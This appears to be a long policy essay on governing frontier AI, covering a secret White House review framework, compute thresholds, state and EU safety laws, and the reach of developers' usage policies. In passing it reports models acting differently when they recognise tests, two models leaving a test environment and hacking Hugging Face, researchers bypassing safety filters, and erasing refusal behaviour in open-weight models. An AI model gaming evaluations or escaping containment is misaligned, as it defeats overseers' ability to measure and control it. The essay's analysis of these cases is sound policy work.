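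Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Most of what is known comes from leaks. Nolan was told that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either term. It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

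That omission also worried small developers. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. On 9 September, 28 groups ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and lead to regulatory capture. They added that Congress needed to see the framework to legislate.

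Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the White House's AI pre-release review framework. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one of them is the seven-page framework itself.

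Officials could work this quickly partly because the framework is voluntary. An agency that imposes a duty must usually go through public rulemaking, but officials can skip that step when they ask companies to volunteer. The order therefore shows that government can produce a policy in two months, but it is weaker evidence that government can write binding rules as quickly. Government can also bind a company quickly when an older law gives it the power. That same month, it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

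### Who gains from skipping the public

The strongest reason for secrecy is that a published cyber test would show attackers what the government worries about and let developers train their models to pass. That might justify classifying the test questions, but it is a poor reason to hide which kinds of model the framework covers. If the agencies had taken comments for even 30 days, small developers would have asked what "state-of-the-art" meant and whether they could submit open-weight models. Officials might not have changed their decisions, but they would have had to give reasons for them.

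Companies also write their policies without consulting the public. Anthropic's board approves changes to its framework, and no outsider has a right to comment first. But the company does publish the result, which makes it more open than the White House on this point. California's 2025 law goes slightly further by requiring large developers that make a material change to their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

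Acting quickly without consultation is valuable in an emergency, when a developer has to add a safeguard at once. But a general rule for how dangerous a model must be before the developer holds it back shapes many later releases and the whole market, and a few weeks' delay for outside criticism would matter little by comparison.

Advocates of self-governance usually describe companies' speed as the ability to add protection, such as by tightening a threshold within a week of a bad test. The same speed lets a board loosen that threshold because a rival has launched a better product. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to guard against. Opus 4 was the first model it held to that standard.

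A federal agency would have found such a change much harder, because it has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one. In 1981 the US road-safety regulator scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and two years later the Supreme Court ruled that it had not given adequate reasons. The procedure that delays a good rule also protects it from hasty repeal. Executive orders lack that protection. President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The White House's unpublished framework is as easy to change as a company's policy, and outsiders would have more trouble noticing if it changed.

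### Ways to make law faster

Several legal tools narrow the gap between law and AI development, but a legislature has to create most of them in advance. Congress has not done so for frontier AI, so U.S. law lags further behind than it has to.

One way for law to keep up is for a statute to set the aim and let an agency adjust the details. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that number without a new statute, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The drawback is that unelected officials make decisions with large consequences. In the United States, the courts are a further obstacle. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to say plainly what the agency may change.

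Emergency powers work much faster. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded similar aircraft the next day, using authority Congress had given it decades earlier. An AI agency with the same authority could stop a release while it investigated, so companies would not be the only ones able to react in time. But nobody outside the agency can object beforehand, and officials may define "emergency" too broadly. In late 2021 the US workplace-safety agency used its emergency powers to require large employers to have staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or regularly tested, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule within weeks of the first deadline.

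A statute can also require companies to meet whatever version of an outside standard is current. Without such a clause, a law can become outdated when the standard changes. In 1990 Congress tied escalating penalties in the US Clean Air Act to the ozone limit then in force, even though the same law required the regulator to review the limit every five years. When the regulator changed the limit in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. But with automatic updating, whoever writes the standard in effect writes the law, and for frontier AI that would often be the developers' own engineers. US federal agencies may also normally adopt only a specific edition of a private standard, and need a new rule to adopt the next. Standards can be late too, as when European standards bodies fell behind on technical standards for the AI Act. Partly for that reason, the Commission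 proposed in November 2025 to postpone some of the Act's main duties.

Lawmakers can instead write review or expiry dates into the law. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, suggests in the Washington Examiner article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that any compulsory self-regulatory scheme for AI should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. California's 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars required a review every two years. The reviews let the state adapt to what carmakers could achieve, but they also brought repeated delays, uncertainty and strategic behaviour. Hoefer makes a similar complaint about Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, leaving national companies to keep up with each change. Anthropic revised its policy about once every seven months between 2023 and early 2026. If a government changed binding rules that often, every developer would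 have to adapt each time, and the smallest would have the fewest staff to spare for it.

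## Would detailed rules lock in outdated safety techniques?

Even a legislature that could act within weeks might do harm by writing a technique into law just before engineers found a better one. The third premise of the case for self-governance rests on this danger, usually called lock-in.

Suppose a statute required every developer to screen users' requests with a particular kind of filter. Companies would build it, train staff to run it and teach auditors to check it. A few years later, researchers might find that monitoring activity inside the model catches a larger share of dangerous answers. A company that adopted the new method would still have to pay to run the old filter, and the regulator would give it no credit for the improvement. Many companies would put off the change, and researchers would have fewer buyers for further improvements. Some groups would also lobby to keep the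 rule, including the firms that sell the old filter, the consultants who certify it, and the developers who have already paid for it and would like newcomers to pay too. The people who stood to gain from changing the rule would be less organised.

### Headlights, coal and passwords

American headlight rules delayed a better technique by about a decade. The federal standard, which dates from the late 1960s, recognised two beams, low and high, and set how bright each could be at fixed points in front of the car. Adaptive headlights keep the high beam on and dim only the part that would dazzle an oncoming driver, so their light matched neither pattern. Drivers in Europe could buy them by the early 2010s. Toyota asked the US road-safety regulator to change the standard in 2013. The regulator proposed an amendment in 2018 and adopted it in February 2022, after Congress had ordered it to act. Meanwhile,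 Audi sold some cars in America with the hardware fitted but switched off.

Carmakers themselves had asked for the change, and hardly anyone defended the old headlights. The wording of the standard and a slow procedure were enough to cause the delay. The regulator had defined good performance by the headlights that existed at the time. It had not meant to prescribe a design, because its founding law tells it to regulate how equipment performs.

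Some coal companies did profit from the old technique. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make new coal plants cut the sulphur in their smoke by a percentage. In practice every new plant needed a scrubber, an expensive device that removes sulphur from the smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) traced the rule to an alliance between environmental groups and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers. In 1990 Congress replaced the percentage with a cap on power plants' total emissions, and many plants met it by switching to western coal.

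Rules requiring regular password changes outlasted the advice they were based on. In 2003 Bill Burr, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote guidance that encouraged organisations to make people change their passwords regularly. In 2010 three computer scientists at the University of North Carolina tested the idea on the password histories of more than 7,700 old accounts. Given a previous password, their software could work out the next one within three seconds in 41% of cases, because people tend to change only a character or two. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017. But the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards kept its 90-day limit and offered no alternative until 2022, so a shop that followed the new advice in 2018 could fail its audit.

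### Thresholds set in training computation

Frontier AI laws usually define which models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's 10²⁵. The threshold is part of the legal definition in both states, while in the EU it creates a presumption of systemic risk that a developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The measure is popular because a company can predict it before training starts and outsiders can estimate it.

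The computation threshold's main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in September 2025, when California passed its law, would need only about 10²⁵ by the end of 2027, and the law would not cover it. The month after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the threshold would not capture DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

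A training count also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Suppose a model breaks into a certain network once in every 100 attempts. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Anyone willing to pay for 300 attempts has a far more dangerous tool, yet the training count is the same. AISI's measurements changed for the same reason when it raised its caps on computing power.

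The threshold can also become too broad, because more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* mentions critics' worry that the threshold also creates a "regulatory cliff", where a developer might stop training just short of it to avoid the law.

An outdated threshold does less harm than an outdated technique because it never forces a company to use an inferior method. It is also easy to correct if somebody has the power to change the number. In California only the legislature has that power, though from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general make the changes directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but legislators removed that power.

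### Tests that models can recognise

A statute that required a particular test before release would become outdated faster. Models may come to score near the test's maximum, as they have on Anthropic's tests of automated research, or recognise that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Developers have released much more capable models since.

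Suppose a model helps with 5% of dangerous requests in ordinary use but only 0.1% when it recognises a test, and the law sets a limit of 1% on a prescribed test. If the model recognises half the questions as a test, it will help with about 2.6% overall and fail. If the next version recognises 90%, it will help with about 0.6% and pass, though it is just as dangerous to the public.

Researchers have begun to find ways around the problem. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed when it noticed a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more. A statute that set a passing score would put a developer using this better method at a disadvantage to a rival that ran the test in the ordinary way, because the developer's model would score worse.

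### Three ways to write a rule

Everything so far counts against prescriptive rules, but legislators have other options.

| Kind of rule | Example for frontier AI | What can go out of date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Ask the model these 500 chemistry questions before release | The technique | Companies must keep using it |
| Outcome-based | Do not release a model that gives a novice real help with a nerve agent | The test of whether the model gives real help | Somebody has to measure the outcome |
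| Plan-based | Write, publish and follow a plan for managing chemical-weapons risk | The company's plan | The plan may be weak |

The 1990 cap on sulphur worked as an outcome-based rule because inspectors could measure what came out of each chimney. Nobody can yet measure the risk that humans lose control of an AI system. Tests do exist for some cyberattacks, but the regulator has to be able to replace them, or the rule will become outdated, as the headlight standard did.

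Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it", in this case the developers. Khan proposes ordinary public rulemaking instead, although it is slower. Some proposals would have private bodies, rather than an agency, check the outcomes.

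Plan-based laws, which scholars call management-based regulation, avoid much of this difficulty. In a 2003 article with that title, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that the approach suits industries where companies differ widely and government can't easily measure results. Under this approach, for example, American meat plants must identify the points where contamination could enter and write a plan to control each one.

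### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a plan-based law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with models above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law doesn't set the danger thresholds or specify which tests to run.

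The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "very light-touch".

Legislators chose SB 53's approach partly because of the lock-in problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the paper, the law lets companies design the safeguards and gives the state evidence for better laws later.

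The drawback is that California can punish a company for breaking its plan but not for writing a poor one. A developer could comply even if it set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. Khan found a similar gap in the federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, under which yearly audits would check whether a developer had followed its own framework.

SB 53's definitions can still go out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The law treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured. Its other definitions cover stolen weights that lead to injury, disasters on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and some kinds of deception by a model. The law did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI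 safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called that a mistake. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including wider incident reporting and mandatory independent checks (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included an outcome-based rule that barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits that ban and follows SB 53 closely, though it is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost $3 million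 each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, can also add reporting requirements without a new statute. Large developers must register by the day the law takes effect, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law.

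The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Under the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, each signatory writes a safety framework and decides what level of risk it considers acceptable. The code goes further than SB 53 by naming four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also asks for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, a phrase that doesn't need amending when methods improve.

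Other parts of the code concern how a company is organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks and for providing assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Requirements like these should become outdated more slowly than any test.

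Most leading developers have signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can therefore challenge a weak plan in a way that California can't, provided it hears of the problem. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

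### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It is meant to reduce political lock-in by requiring the defenders of an outdated rule to win a vote to keep it, rather than leaving its opponents to win a vote to remove it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that released the September letter to Trump, wants a federal law of this kind. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes binding federal standards for developers' frameworks, government examinations, and confidential reports on how far AI has automated the companies' research. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Reviews of its parts would be spread over the later years to give Congress evidence before it voted.

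Nine years is far too long to leave a technical rule unchanged. If the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 12,000-fold in that time. ARI therefore wants the regulator to review the computation threshold and the safety standards on a shorter fixed cycle, and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do. Under its proposal, the regulator could raise safety standards but not lower them. Applying that rule to specific techniques would lock them in by design, so ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement as long as the public kept the same margin of safety. But comparing the safety margins of two techniques requires measurements that AI safety often lacks.

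A sunset clause can also end a good law by accident. From 2007 the US government required high-risk chemical plants to write security plans. Officials could reject a plan for failing to meet the required results, but not for lacking a particular security measure. This came close to avoiding lock-in while still keeping out bad plans. The law lapsed in July 2023, when the Senate failed to renew it, although the House had voted almost unanimously to do so.

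### Regulating before the science is ready

Supporters of binding rules can point out that governments regulated other dangerous technologies long before anyone fully understood them. The United States began certifying aircraft in 1926, decades before metal fatigue destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954 and engineers learned how dangerous it was. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked, only 14 years after doctors published the first modern randomised trial. Regulators licensed nuclear reactors for about two decades before the first full study of accident probabilities. The rules also helped produce the science, since drug companies ran large trials to meet the regulator's requirements.

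*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules but still supports mandatory transparency as a starting point. That position is a good answer to anyone who thinks government should wait until AI safety is a mature science.

Prescriptive rules have a much worse record than broad ones. The 1962 drug law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and it has remained usable because it leaves the method to the regulator and its scientists. By contrast, a 1974 rule on the emergency cooling of nuclear reactors told operators which equations to use, and made them add 20% to a 1971 estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. Years of research showed that the method was too cautious, and in 1988 the regulator allowed more realistic calculations. The outdated rule wasted money but did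 not endanger the public, which is the less harmful kind of error. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration replaced many of its detailed design rules for small aircraft in 2016, partly because they made newer safety equipment expensive to install.

### Industry standards can lock in techniques too

The payment card industry's rule that passwords be changed every 90 days came from a council that Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded in 2006, not from a legislature. NIST, a government agency, dropped that advice five years before the council loosened its rule. Nevada had already passed a law requiring businesses that take cards to follow the council's current standard, so the state's requirement changed only when the council updated it.

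Whether a rule locks in outdated techniques depends more on what a company loses by departing from it than on who wrote it. Microsoft easily dropped password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019 because nobody was required to follow them. By contrast, a shop that failed its payment card security audit risked fines or losing the ability to accept cards. A joint code for frontier AI would lock in techniques in the same way if customers or insurers required companies to be certified under it. A company can change its own framework more easily, but that framework doesn't bind other companies.

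The lock-in objection is therefore decisive against a statute that names a safety technique or test, and strong against a computation threshold that only a legislature can change. An outcome-based rule can avoid the problem if a regulator can replace the test, although no test for loss of control is good enough to enforce yet. The objection barely applies to a duty to write and follow a plan, which is the core of the laws in California and New York and of the EU's code. It is also not a reason to deny a regulator the power to reject a weak plan, as American officials could do with chemical plants, because the regulator would not have to say which technique a better plan should use.

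## Company policies that apply across borders

The fourth premise of the case for self-governance is that a frontier developer's policies apply across borders and protect people in countries with weak or no AI laws. Similarly, the payment card council's password rule applied to shops in both Norway and Nevada, although Norwegian legislators never voted on it.

### Private rule-makers before AI

Political scientists studied such rules as "transnational private governance" long before frontier AI. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli examined three powerful private rule-makers: the International Accounting Standards Board, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Governments gave them authority partly because common rules bring economic benefits and partly because public regulators often lacked the expertise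 and resources to write the rules. Advocates of AI self-governance give similar reasons.

A private body of this kind often has no serious rival in its field, so its standard becomes the rule worldwide, as Büthe and Mattli explain in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). They found that some countries still influence the content more than others, with American interests tending to prevail in private rules for financial markets and European interests in private rules for products. They attribute this to domestic institutions, which vary in how well they spread information about upcoming standards and combine local companies' views.

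Governments can keep some control over private rules. EU law has required listed companies to use the accounting board's standards since 2005, but the EU must endorse each standard first. In 2004 it endorsed a standard on financial instruments but left out parts that many banks had opposed. Developers' usage policies do not need government endorsement.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *The Governance Triangle* (2009) classifies regulatory schemes by who runs them. States, companies and non-governmental organisations each occupy a corner of the triangle, and joint schemes lie between the corners. Abbott and Snidal argue that good regulation needs independence, representativeness, expertise and the operational capacity to put rules into practice. Companies tend to be strong on expertise and capacity but weak on independence and representativeness. A frontier developer that writes its own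 policy belongs in the companies' corner and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) shows how a private rule can cross borders. Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The next year, environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the FSC, which writes standards for managing forests. Independent inspectors check any forest whose owner applies. Each company that then handles the wood, from the sawmill to the furniture maker, needs its own certificate to sell it under the FSC label. When the American retailer Home Depot promised in 1999 to favour certified wood, forest owners in other countries gained a reason to apply, whatever their own laws required.

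But forest owners can ignore the FSC if their buyers don't require its certification. Most of the forest it certifies is in Europe and North America, although tropical deforestation was a main reason for founding it. Parts of the timber industry also set up rival labels.

### From a company document to a programmer in Nairobi

Frontier developers reach far more people directly than the FSC does. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and the number has grown since. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a three-day-old model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company and Anthropic customer, plans to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries.

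A company's usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a model. Its list of supported countries determines who can become a customer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic leave out China and Russia. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by owners from unsupported countries, so a Chinese firm can't get around the list through a subsidiary in Singapore.

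OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave, and the companies use these documents in training. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec have a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and the business's instructions outrank the user's. A Kenyan bank that built an assistant on an OpenAI model could therefore limit what the assistant discussed, but couldn't lift OpenAI's bans.

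Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from using Claude to break into computer systems, and automated filters help enforce the ban. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the filters on a new model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government to train a stricter filter and deployed it worldwide on 1 July.

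If a programmer in Nairobi had asked Fable 5 that day to find security holes in her firm's payment software, and the filter had flagged her request, she would have seen a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would have answered instead. The rule would have applied to her without any decision by Kenya's parliament. The filter might also have flagged some of her harmless requests, since Anthropic warned that it would do this more often during ordinary coding.

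The company can enforce such a filter because requests pass through a system it controls. A rule that exists only in a contract is weaker. Anthropic supplied the US military with a special version of Claude that had no filter able to block a request. The usage policy was then "a purely contractual limit", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means or directly see how the military used the model.

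### Models that anyone can run

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model. Its usage policy becomes a clause in a licence, and users can run the model without the developer's filters. Training still shapes the model's behaviour, but users can undo much of its effect. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Erasing that pattern stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests.

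Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024, news reports said that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had used an early Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not cut off the researchers' access because the model could be downloaded and run without an account.

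The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, and American companies' policies don't apply to them. Chinese rules also affect how these models respond abroad. Since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's models often avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, even from users in other countries. Users can also remove these restrictions. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer such questions.

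How much this weakens the fourth premise depends on whom a rule is meant to stop. Most people use a company's own app, so a teenager who asks on impulse how to make a poison will be refused. A determined criminal group will look for the model that refuses least. A closed developer's rule mostly delays such a group until an open-weight model reaches the same ability, which has lately taken months rather than years. A joint promise like the Seoul commitments, which firms from several countries signed in 2024, would prevent this only if every leading publisher of weights kept it.

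### Nineteen days in June

A developer's home government can also block foreign access to the developer's models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

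The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, and argued that the finding was too minor to justify a recall. When Anthropic repeated the work, less capable models found the same software flaws. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company known for publishing its models' weights. Anthropic ran this test itself while disputing the order, but if the result is right, the order stopped Anthropic's customers from using an ability they could get from a Chinese supplier.

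On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the terms in a letter, including a promise by Anthropic to look for and deal with security problems proactively. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests.

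So the programmer in Nairobi lost the model because of an American order, and got it back on terms that American officials had negotiated. A foreign government had partly set the policy that applied to her. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a future order easier to carry out. They would probably also make one easier to issue, because Americans would keep their access and have less reason to complain.

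### The Pentagon's challenge to a usage policy

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to the content of the company's usage policy itself. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system kills without human control. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

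On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the department formally applied the label. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

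The department had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the label | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Anthropic sued | 9 March 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
| Early ruling | | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the label |
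| Main ruling | 27 August: Judge Rita Lin found for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: the judges upheld the label by 2 to 1 |
| Next step | The government was expected to fight the ruling | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She permanently blocked the label issued under the procurement law but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk. The appeals court majority held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s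 Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government's best argument is about democracy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, responded to the August ruling by saying that a company can decline the military's business but can't expect to become embedded in its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Hegseth had made a similar point about vetoes at the February meeting. Anthropic answered that it had claimed no say over particular operations and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

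That answer is sound for a customer that can leave easily but weaker for one that can't. The department wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even as the department barred other contractors from dealing with the company, which suggests it could not leave easily. Still, a customer's dependence is a better reason for clearer contracts and a second supplier than for a penalty meant for saboteurs.

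On the fourth premise, the dispute shows that a usage policy binds a government only as long as that government prefers the product to the alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic kept its two rules at the risk of losing hundreds of millions of dollars or more in contracts, but it could not stop the department from seeking another model for the same work.

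### Rules without a vote

Even where a company's policy reaches people abroad, they had no part in making it. A review in the library magazine Choice, quoted by Princeton University Press, called the bodies in Büthe and Mattli's book "unaccountable nongovernmental authorities". The description fits a frontier developer better than it fits the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). ChatGPT's users have no votes at OpenAI, whereas the FSC divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members, and within each group equally between members from richer and poorer countries.

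The objection that a company is imposing foreign values has little force against some rules. Almost every country has joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons, so few people could raise it when a company refuses to help with nerve gas. The objection has more force where countries disagree, or where a company weighs one interest against another. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. A customer in a country with a history of political surveillance might weigh privacy against security differently.

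An AI developer's home country also tends to fare better under the company's rules. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance protected Americans, while its military policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. When the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A health ministry in a small country might have waited longer for a fix. In 2023, Anthropic researchers led by Esin Durmus compared a language model's answers with international opinion surveys and found that, by default, the answers were closest to views in the United States and some European and South American countries.

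Defenders of company policies reply that users can leave. A company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to listen to them, and a programmer annoyed by one model's filter can try another model. But leaving works only against rules that are too strict. If a rule is too lax, the people harmed may never have been customers. A hospital in Mombasa can't stop an attacker from using a chatbot by cancelling its own subscription. And people who leave for a model with fewer restrictions lose the protection claimed in the fourth premise.

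A stronger reply is that most governments could not act alone. Few have staff who can test a frontier model, and a developer might simply withdraw from a small market that demanded its own version. For many countries, the realistic alternative to a company's rule is no rule, so a company's ban on helping with hacking is worth having even where no one voted for it.

This justifies having a rule, but not letting the company write it alone. Governments are also less helpless than the reply suggests. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Italy is a rich country backed by EU privacy law, but smaller states can pool their efforts. In November 2024 Kenya, eight other countries and the EU founded a network of AI safety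 institutes, though the network can't order a company to do anything. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could in principle hold licences from several governments.

Developers could also consult more people before they write the rules. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and changed parts of the Model Spec in response. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

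### How far European law reaches

EU law also applies across borders. The AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Companies follow strict European rules elsewhere too if the European market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions would cost more than following one standard. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect.

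Frontier AI partly meets the second condition. Training a model is expensive, so a developer has good reason to train one model for all its markets. If European law leads a company to test whether that model could help someone make biological weapons, and the company fixes the problems it finds before release, people in Nairobi benefit too. But a company can easily vary by country whether it offers a product, which features it turns on and which filters it runs. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

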